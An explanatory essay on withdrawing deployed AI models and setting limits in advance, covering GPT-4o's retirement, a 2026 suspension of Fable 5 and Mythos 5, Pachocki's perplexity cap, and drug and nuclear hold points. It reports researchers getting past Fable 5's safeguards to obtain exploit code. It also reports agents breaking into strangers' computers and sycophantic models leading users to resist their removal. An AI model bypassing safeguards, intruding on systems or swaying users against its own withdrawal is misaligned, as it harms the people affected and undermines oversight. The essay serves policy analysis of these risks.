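Withdrawal means taking a deployed model out of use for some or all users. The mildest form is a rollback to the earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. A developer can also restrict who may use a model, or switch off one feature, such as payments, and leave the rest running. Retiring a model removes it for everyone, usually in favour of a newer one.

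However gradually a developer approaches the release of open weights, it cannot recall them afterwards, because it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. If 10,000 people download a model and 99 per cent of them delete it on request, 100 copies remain, and anyone who has one can post it again. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, open-weight models have so far escaped American export restrictions because no one can practically contain them after publication. Governments and companies can still strengthen defences, for example by fixing software flaws that the model could exploit.

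Even with a hosted model, some effects outlast the withdrawal. Recipients still have the emails that an agent sent, and a rival may already have trained its own model on the withdrawn model's answers.

### Galactica and GPT-4o

| Case | Cause | Who decided | Time to act | Users affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, November 2022 | It wrote convincing but false scientific text | Meta | Three days from launch | Visitors to a public demo | The demo closed, but the weights stayed available |
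| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI launched GPT-5 to replace it | OpenAI | No notice | Its users among ChatGPT's more than 700 million | It returned for all paying users within five days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Few people still chose it | OpenAI | 15 days' notice | About 0.1 per cent of users on any day | It left ChatGPT, with an extension for organisations |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | The US government feared that people could bypass its safeguards | The Commerce Department, then Anthropic | About 90 minutes | Everyone with access | It returned after 19 days with stricter filters |
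| Mythos 5, June 2026 | The same order | The Commerce Department, then Anthropic | About 90 minutes | Selected organisations | Some regained access after about 14 days, others later |

Meta trained Galactica on scientific papers to help researchers summarise and write about science. Users soon got it to write nonsense in the style of an encyclopedia, including a history of bears in space, and Meta closed the demo after three days. This caused Meta some embarrassment, but hardly anyone can have come to rely on the demo in that time. Meta had also published the weights, so closing the demo only removed the easiest way to use the model.

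GPT-4o had been part of ChatGPT for over a year when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave ordinary users no transition period before removing the older models. Users protested, and some cancelled their subscriptions (Ticong, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back. By 12 August all paying users had it again by default, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

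OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports OpenAI's stated reason, that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day. For 700 million users, that is 700,000 people. The percentage also understates the model's popularity, because free users could no longer choose it. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those with a choice.

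This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Most users had six months beforehand to get used to newer models, which suggests that time and a good replacement make withdrawal easier. Some of the people most attached to GPT-4o may also have left ChatGPT by then.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations to use in defending against cyberattacks. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to deny foreign nationals access to both, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in that time,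 so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks called the danger grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit.

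This is an argument from marginal risk. If the tests were fair, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop that attack, since attackers could use other models. But Anthropic ran the tests and had a strong interest in the result. The government gave no details of its concern in the order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so outsiders had little evidence from the government to weigh against Anthropic's.

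The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send such a letter without public consultation. It cited two provisions:

- a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered nearly all foreigners; and
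- a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or code. Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to change that. The government could respond that answers that help people build cyber weapons are themselves controlled technology, or that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible, but Harvard Law Review was more doubtful.

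The export controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days, and slightly later through cloud providers such as Amazon. The government allowed a first group to access Mythos 5 on 26 June, 14 days after the order. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts that group at about 100 organisations. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners.

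### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models stayed available. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), new conversations moved to the customer's default model or to Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model. Conversations already under way with Fable 5 ended with an error, and other companies' software could no longer reach the model. Some companies may have been using it without knowing. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a system set to adopt the latest model automatically could have switched to Fable 5.

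Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, had Canadian developers working in Canada. On 23 June it sued the US government, claiming "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion may well have lost some work, but existential harm is hard to believe because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, Legion could still use Opus 4.8, and its competitors had lost Fable 5 too.

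The withdrawal may also have made some people less safe. CEPA, a think tank, argued that it hurt the defenders who were using the models to stop cyberattacks. A regulator that considers only the attacks a withdrawal prevents will miss this harm.

When Anthropic restored the model, it added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the restored model censored basic questions about biology.

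### Whether withdrawal is becoming more expensive

The cost of withdrawal affects how much evidence a developer needs before it acts. Let p be the probability that a model will cause a serious harm that withdrawal would prevent, H the size of that harm and C the cost of withdrawal. Withdrawal is worthwhile when:

p > C / H

Suppose a deployed model might cause $1 billion of harm. If withdrawing it costs $10 million, a probability of harm above 1 per cent justifies withdrawal. If withdrawal costs $200 million, the probability must be above 20 per cent, so even a careful company will wait longer. A company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm will wait longer still. Its threshold is 10 per cent in the first case and 200 per cent in the second, where it would never withdraw the model voluntarily.

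Developers now have more revenue to lose. Anthropic said its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and the defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, claiming that the dispute put "hundreds of millions of dollars" at near-term risk (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate because it was seeking relief in court, and the estimate was for losing customers rather than withdrawing a model.

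Withdrawing one model should cost much less, because most customers can move to another from the same company. At $5 billion a year, 19 days of revenue is about $260 million. If 90 per cent of that business moved to the company's other models, the loss would be about $26 million.

There is also some evidence that businesses are becoming more dependent on AI. Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the Indian technology company AppSquadz, told NDTV that losing a model can disrupt entire processes that a firm has redesigned around AI, but none of the executives NDTV quotes gives a figure for the damage. The government gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude, which suggests that replacing a supplier takes much longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5. However, the government did not measure how long agencies needed.

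People can also become attached to a model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests over GPT-4o, quotes a user who felt that even a more capable model could not replace a companion called Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) records similar grief in Japanese and English comments, though some of the English ones were ordinary complaints about performance. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 57,000 of the protesters' posts and found that 30 per cent concerned either experiences with GPT-4o or how OpenAI had responded and whether users could trust it. Because these posts came from a protest movement, they cannot show how common such attachment was among all users.

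Users' attachment to a model is especially awkward when it comes from the same fault that makes withdrawal desirable. GPT-4o was known for pleasing people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. The model could do this without intending to. A developer that trains models on users' approval may end up with models whose withdrawal users strongly oppose.

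Customers who can easily switch to a rival can keep working when a developer withdraws a model, but the developer is more reluctant to withdraw it because they may not come back. When switching is hard, the developer risks less revenue but its customers suffer more. OpenAI restored GPT-4o while subscribers were cancelling, which fits the first case, though we don't know how many cancelled or how much this influenced the decision.

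Developers can change hosted models within hours and often replace versions. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after releasing it. Developers can limit the disruption from each change by giving customers a newer model that does the same work at least as well.

These routine replacements are weak evidence about the cost of removing an ability for which there is no equal substitute. Fable 5 is a better test, because customers had to return to a less capable model, but it was still a mild one. They had used the new model for three days, and the old one was still running. It would cost far more to withdraw a model after a year of heavy use, or to withdraw several generations at once because they shared a dangerous fault. The cost of replacing a version therefore seems to be low and stable, while the cost of doing without a whole generation is probably rising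 as firms connect more of their work to it. No one has yet measured that second cost, because no major developer has had to pay it. (OpenAI had an easier choice in June 2026, when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as TechCentral reported, because the public had not yet come to rely on it.)

### How to make withdrawal cheaper

A fallback model lets work continue. Agrawal recommends that firms put a layer of software between their own systems and the model so they can change suppliers without rebuilding everything. They also need to test the substitute in advance. National Law Review notes that a firm may have to check a new model against its customer contracts, data rules and industry regulations before using it, which is difficult to do in 90 minutes. An older model from the same developer is usually the easiest substitute, but it may have the same fault. A rival's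 model is less likely to have it, but keeping two systems ready costs more.

Notice periods help when there is no emergency. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), organisations could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April 2026. This gave them 64 days from the announcement instead of 15. If a model is dangerous, however, a notice period prolongs the danger. The developer could then immediately switch off the riskiest permissions, such as making payments, and give notice before removing the rest.

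Contracts can settle who pays when a model is withdrawn. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that after the Fable 5 order, Anthropic offered partial refunds only to people who had bought or upgraded a subscription between 9 and 14 June, while customers in the European Union could use their legal right to cancel within 14 days. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, advised Indian firms to seek protection in their contracts. But heavy penalties for any interruption would make a developer slower to withdraw a dangerous model. A better contract would guarantee refunds and help switching to another model, but exempt urgent safety withdrawals from further penalties.

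Keeping a model's weights makes its withdrawal easier to reverse. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A developer that can restore a model after a false alarm can justify withdrawing it on weaker evidence. The developer still has to protect the stored weights from theft, and it needs enough computers and up-to-date safeguards to run the model again.

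Companies can also rehearse a withdrawal. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly switches off the company's servers during working hours, so that engineers have to design services that survive the loss. A developer could practise removing one feature or one group of users, which might spare it from having to cut off everyone, as Anthropic had to. The firm with the office assistant could turn it off one morning every three months and check whether the accountants can still find and pay the invoices.

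## Fixed limits agreed in advance

Withdrawing a model gets harder the longer people have relied on it, so it is easier to agree on a limit before anyone reaches it. A bright line is a limit stated in advance so clearly that nobody can dispute whether someone has crossed it. For example, the firm with the office assistant could decide at step 1 that the assistant will never make payments.

Danger usually rises smoothly, so any fixed limit is partly arbitrary. If a firm lets an AI assistant pay invoices of up to £500, an invoice for £501 is hardly more dangerous. But the same is true of each further pound, so if the firm raised the limit whenever the next pound seemed harmless, the limit would no longer restrict what the assistant could pay.

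### Schelling on limits that stand out

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not discuss it beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They chose the station because they expected the other person to think of it too. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out to all of them.

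Schelling used the same idea to explain limits in war. Armies used almost no poison gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. "No gas" was simple enough for enemies to observe without negotiating, whereas allowing some gas would have required them to agree on how much, where and in what circumstances. He thought the line between nuclear and conventional weapons worked similarly. A small nuclear bomb can do less damage than a large conventional raid, but once someone has used a nuclear weapon, there is no equally obvious place to stop.

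*Arms and Influence* (1966) describes what happens without a fixed limit. A child whose parents have told him not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If they allow that, he stands up, since no more of him is wet than before. He wades about, goes a little deeper, and soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

Even a limit that everyone recognizes can fail, as the 38th parallel between North and South Korea did. North Korean troops crossed it in June 1950 and United Nations troops crossed it the other way that autumn, because each side thought it had more to gain by crossing. Armies had better reasons not to use gas, because the enemy could retaliate in kind.

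### Scott Alexander's fence

Scott Alexander's 2012 essay "Schelling fences on slippery slopes" applies the idea to someone whose values change at each step. In its example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, but someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity, and then he gets the same offer again.

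Gandhi might sensibly decide to take five pills and stop at 95 per cent of his original reluctance to kill. But by the time he decides about the sixth pill, he already cares a little less about pacifism. If he is always comfortable becoming 5 points more violent than he is now, he will go on to 90 per cent, then 85, and eventually become a murderer.

In Alexander's solution, Gandhi swears in advance to stop at five pills. If he does not trust his oath, he can give his most valuable possessions to a friend and ask the friend to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The number five is arbitrary, but he collects $5 million and remains very peaceful.

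Quinn's self-torturer goes too far because he cannot tell neighbouring settings apart. Gandhi could go too far even if he measured every step perfectly. NASA's managers came closer to Gandhi's position when they began to regard burnt seals as normal, and an AI company could end up there too if it judged each extension by what it had already come to accept.

Alexander also shows how a fixed limit can hold a group together. Suppose 49 per cent of voters want to ban religion, and the rest belong to 51 small faiths with 1 per cent each. If the believers let the government ban three unpopular faiths, and those faiths' members lose the vote, opponents of religion outnumber the remaining believers 49 to 48. The faiths would have been safer if they had all defended the rule "ban none", even for faiths they disliked.

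### When a line beats case-by-case judgement

Holding a line means giving up some steps that would have been safe. Let B be the yearly benefit lost in this way and H the harm of a disaster. Let j be the yearly chance of a disaster if people judge each case, and l the chance if they hold the line. The line is better when:

(j − l) × H > B

Suppose H is 400 units and B is 10. If judgement carries a 5 per cent risk and the line a 1 per cent risk, the line saves 16 units a year and loses 10. If better reviewers reduce the risk under judgement to 3 per cent, the line saves only 8 units, and judgement is the better method. Judgement is also better if the reviewers' risk is still 5 per cent but the line is in the wrong place and leaves a 4 per cent risk, because the line then saves only 4 units.

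The same reviewers usually have to estimate j, and people who have drifted tend not to know that they have. This is a reason to set the limit somewhat lower than a confident reviewer would like.

A fixed limit does little good if the people it restrains can set it aside. NASA kept waiving its own constraint on shuttle launches, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. A limit can also make matters worse by making everything below it seem approved. A firm that bans payments above £500 may stop checking payments of £499, although a thousand of them total nearly half a million pounds.

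### Four kinds of line for AI

A fixed limit on AI should be measurable, tied to danger, hard to game and easy for rivals to agree on, but no proposed limit does well on all four criteria.

| Line | Measurable? | Tied to danger? | Hard to game? | Stands out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, and predictable before training | Loosely, and less each year | Fairly, but better methods need less compute | A round number, though others would do |
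| Dangerous capability | With difficulty, after training | Closely | Not if the model recognises tests or the developer marks its own | Only with an agreed test |
| Prohibited behaviour | Only if someone notices it | Closely | Depends on the wording | Strongly, when the ban is total |
| Model quality, by log-perplexity | Precisely, on a fixed text | By past association | Not without outside checks | Weakly |

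Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York apply their rules for frontier models above 10^26. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10^25 in about 29 days, so a developer knows well in advance that it will exceed the threshold. California also counts later fine-tuning, so a company cannot avoid the state's threshold by splitting training into stages.

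But the link between compute and danger weakens as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model with the same abilities as one that needed 10^25 operations would need only about 1.25 × 10^24 two years later, well below the EU's threshold. These thresholds also don't prohibit anything; a developer that crosses one may continue but takes on extra duties, such as assessing risks.

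Prohibited behaviours come closest to Schelling's "no gas". In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Their suggestions included bans on giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

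The nuclear ban is clear because the permitted amount is zero. The ban on self-improvement is harder to apply because it depends on the word "significantly". Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research, and people could argue about whether that share breaches such a ban or whether twice that share would. The share could also rise gradually from one figure to the other.

A clear ban on behaviour can also come too late. Almost everyone would agree that an AI agent must not break into a stranger's computer, but agents from several companies did so in 2026, and the Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach for months. Such a ban needs a second, earlier limit on what the agents can do or connect to.

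### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on model quality. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of what a modern model can do comes from training it to predict a very large body of data. A measure of how well it predicts should therefore track general ability better than tests of particular skills.

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If p₁ is the probability that a model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for N tokens, then:

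log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The score is the logarithm of perplexity (presumably the natural logarithm, as is usual). Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

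| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a recent model) | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.70 to 0.68 (expected) | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50 to 51% | New abilities that OpenAI cannot yet name |

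Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for over a year. After it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76, the answers suddenly came one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also warns that AI could help produce many rapid advances in training "as soon as 2027", faster than monitoring is likely to improve.

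Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on a concrete milestone they must reach before anyone exceeds that limit. Further limits would follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls such monitoring promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve.

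A limit at an unfamiliar level of quality makes sense if new abilities appear there without warning, because setting the limit doesn't require anyone to predict them. Developers can also measure perplexity during training, before a model has any tools or users.

### What perplexity leaves out

Mint quotes Pachocki on four weaknesses of perplexity. Laboratories use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It misses progress made after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. And nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in intelligence, so a small error in setting the limit could matter a great deal.

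Laboratories' scores are hard to compare partly because they count tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. If a model divided the same code into 30 per cent more tokens but predicted the whole of it equally well, its score would fall from 0.99 to 0.76. That drop equals the entire difference between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved the mathematical problems. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy. The arithmetic is easy, since a laboratory can divide the total by the number of characters, but rivals would still have to agree on the text and let someone check the results. OpenAI's own figures come from private code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them.

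The omission of later training is more serious. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although they are almost three years apart. In that time, the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's best model grew roughly a hundredfold. A limit set just below GPT-4's score could have allowed nearly all of this progress.

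In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure the gap using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line that uses a model's perplexity and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the scores of the best open-weight models rose by 13.3. A cap on perplexity might therefore leave AI improving at 52 per cent of its present speed (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent).

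This would still be a large slowdown, but it is probably close to the most a cap could achieve. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move staff and computers to later training. Ivanov also cautions that results from open-weight models may not hold for the leading closed ones. One criticism of OpenAI's graph is that recent models do better on code because developers train them on more of it, but Ivanov got much the same result with ordinary web text.

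Companies usually try to make their models look better on a test, but a cap would reward them for making their models look worse. Ivanov imagines a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z because it assigns zero probability to the right token. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, expects developers to find ways to raise a model's perplexity while barely affecting the abilities they want. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game, but agrees that deliberate sabotage would work.

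*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that even an honest score does not always identify the more accurate model. Suppose there are two possible tokens each time. One model always gives the right token a 51 per cent chance, so its first choice is always correct, and its log-perplexity is 0.67. Another gives the right token a 95 per cent chance nine times in ten and a 5 per cent chance the tenth time. Its first choice is wrong one time in ten, but it has a better log-perplexity of 0.35. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers also say a low score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief thinks the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

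Supporters mostly accept these limits. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus was unsure it was the right measure but thought it much better than compute, because much of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A more efficient pretraining method lowers perplexity, but a compute threshold does not detect the improvement.

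### No first limit and no date

*OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date when it might take effect. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) adds that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without these details, developers do not yet have a limit they can follow.

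There may not be much time to choose a limit. The drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and OpenAI already has an internal model that scores better than its latest named one. The expected window includes 0.693, where perplexity is exactly 2. Mathematicians might see that as a natural place to set the limit, but there is no reason to think danger begins there, and a model's loss would change if OpenAI divided its text differently.

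Stein-Perlman objects to the whole approach. If companies stop training models past a certain quality but continue their research, better methods accumulate, and capability could jump when the limit ends. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He would prefer a cap on compute or, failing that, a compulsory delay before deployment. If he is right about the evidence, a temporary limit tied to a milestone nobody can reach will become permanent, and companies will be tempted to accept a weaker milestone.

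OpenAI developed the idea on 30 November. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company wants the test for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the models. Its proposed limit on superintelligence could also rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow. Raising the limit is reasonable if that confidence comes from evidence. But Gandhi was also confident, when he was at 95 per cent, that 90 would be fine, so it matters who judges and whether that person gains by going further.

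### What OpenAI did at its own line

OpenAI has already reached one limit it set for itself. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI had not yet specified them.

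On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach this level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later, reserving its full cyber abilities for a small group.

The threshold led OpenAI to pause some work before it was certain that Astra had crossed it, later tell the public that it had, and restrict what most users could do. A company that compared Astra only with its previous model would have had no set point at which to take these steps.

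But the limit did not keep Astra from users for long. OpenAI declared Astra Critical 25 days after suspecting that it was, and began the release two days later. The framework allowed release once suitable safeguards existed, and OpenAI decided which safeguards were suitable. It had set the limit well in advance, but did not set the conditions for passing it until it had a finished model to release. By then, as with Gandhi's sixth pill, the people choosing the conditions had more to gain from continuing than those who had set the limit.

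## Approval stages and hold points

OpenAI set the requirements for releasing GPT-6 Astra only after finishing the model. Drug companies and nuclear operators are tempted to do the same, because they have spent years on a product by the time they ask to use it. Their regulators therefore set hold points, stages at which work stops by default until a named authority allows it to continue based on stated evidence.

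### How drug trials widen exposure

A drug company tests a new medicine on cells and animals, then on people in three phases.

| Phase | Who takes the drug | Main question | Side effects the trial would probably reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to about 100 people, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? | Those affecting more than 3 people in 100 |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work? | With 300 patients, those affecting more than 1 in 100 |
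| 3 | Up to several thousand patients | Does it do more good than harm? | With 3,000 patients, those affecting more than 1 in 1,000 |

"Probably" here means a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 could easily go undetected in all three phases, so regulators keep monitoring the drug after it goes on sale.

In the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first tests a drug on people, and may start 30 days later unless the FDA objects. The company can therefore begin a small trial without a reply from the FDA, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

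These stages stop most drugs. BIO, an American industry association, calculated from trials between 2011 and 2020 that a drug entering phase 1 had about an 8 per cent chance of reaching the market. About 42 per cent of drugs that entered phase 3 went no further, even after years of development.

Choosing the test before seeing the results also matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large heart disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Ordinary treatment had improved in the meantime, which makes a new drug's benefit harder to show, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

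### TGN1412 and the length of the wait

On 13 March 2006, staff at a private research unit in a London hospital gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. They started the infusions about ten minutes apart. Headaches, pain and fever began roughly an hour after each dose, and within a day all six men were critically ill. They survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

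The British regulator had approved the trial, and the company had completed the animal stage. Later research suggested that the monkeys had been a poor guide, because some of their immune cells lack the molecule that the drug acts on in people. But a longer gap between doses would have protected five of the six men even if nobody had known this. If harm takes time T to appear, and staff leave a gap g between one person and the next, then:

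people exposed before the first harm appears = 1 + T/g, rounded down

If harm takes 60 minutes to appear (T) and doses are 10 minutes apart (g), seven people will have been dosed by the time the first reaction appears, which is more than the number of men who received the drug. With a gap of two hours, only one will have been. The wait between doses must therefore be longer than the time harm takes to appear. An expert group appointed by the British government later recommended dosing one person first and watching for a reaction before continuing.

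People also need time to respond. In January 2016, a volunteer in a trial in Rennes, France, went to hospital one evening after his fifth daily dose of a drug called BIA 10-2474. The next morning, staff gave the other five men in his group another dose. The first volunteer died a week later, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms. The harm had appeared before the next dose, but the people running the trial had not yet understood it and stopped. The wait has to be long enough for harm to appear and for people to understand it and stop. It should allow for the slowest likely reaction, since a wait based on the average one would leave many cases undiscovered.

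The firm with the office assistant could apply the same rule to invoices. If an accountant checks payments once a month, a forged invoice might go unnoticed for a month, so the firm should wait longer than that before raising the assistant's payment limit.

Some harms take longer to detect than any practical waiting period. It took 56 years to get convincing evidence that low exposure to leaded petrol harmed children. When harm is that slow to show, people need to measure an early sign, such as lead in the blood, and limit exposure in the meantime.

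### Starting a nuclear reactor

Operators also bring a reactor to full power in stages. When Ontario Power Generation rebuilt a reactor at Darlington in Canada, which returned to service in 2020, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission set four hold points. The company needed permission to load fuel, to take the reactor out of a shutdown state that prevented a chain reaction, to exceed 1 per cent of full power, and to exceed 35 per cent. A senior official at the regulator released each hold after the company showed that it had finished the required work and tests. Without that evidence, the reactor could not move to the next stage. Nobody had to prove that going further was dangerous, which is what NASA in effect asked Thiokol's engineers to do the night before Challenger's launch.

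The first two hold points come before the reactor runs, because running it makes some parts radioactive and much harder to repair. In the low-power stage, engineers can measure how the reactor behaves and compare this with their predictions while it produces little heat.

American regulators fix the criteria especially early. The operator of a new reactor at Vogtle in Georgia had to meet nearly 400 acceptance criteria before it could load fuel in 2022. These criteria came from its 2012 licence, though the regulator had since approved changes to them.

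AI developers understand their product less well than nuclear engineers understand theirs. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that it could easily take decades of research to make AI risk management as mature as nuclear risk management. He recommends that companies adopt rough commitments early and revise them as they learn, much as they do with their products. This is a good objection to writing detailed criteria into law for ten years, but a company can revise its criteria between models and still settle them before it sees the next model's results.

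### The restricted launches of 2026

An approval stage restrains people when someone sets the criteria beforehand, an independent authority applies them and withholds approval until the evidence is good enough, and earlier stages provide information about later ones. Frontier safety frameworks usually don't withhold approval by default. They set conditions for halting, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes, so work continues unless someone finds the safeguards insufficient.

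Three developers restricted access to new models in 2026. In April, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public and offered it only to selected organisations. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the US government's request, and Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September.

These launches exposed fewer people at first, like phase 1 of a drug trial. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that holding back the company's Mythos model from February to June probably lost it "a significant chunk" of its lead. But the post also says an unauthorised group got access the day Anthropic announced the model.

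It is less clear how much a developer learns from such a stage. An organisation that wants to repair its own software has little reason to get round a model's safeguards, so its experience is a poor guide to what the public will do. Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its public release, and restricted access to Mythos had not prepared Anthropic for it. A better preliminary stage would include people whose job is to defeat the safeguards planned for the public version.

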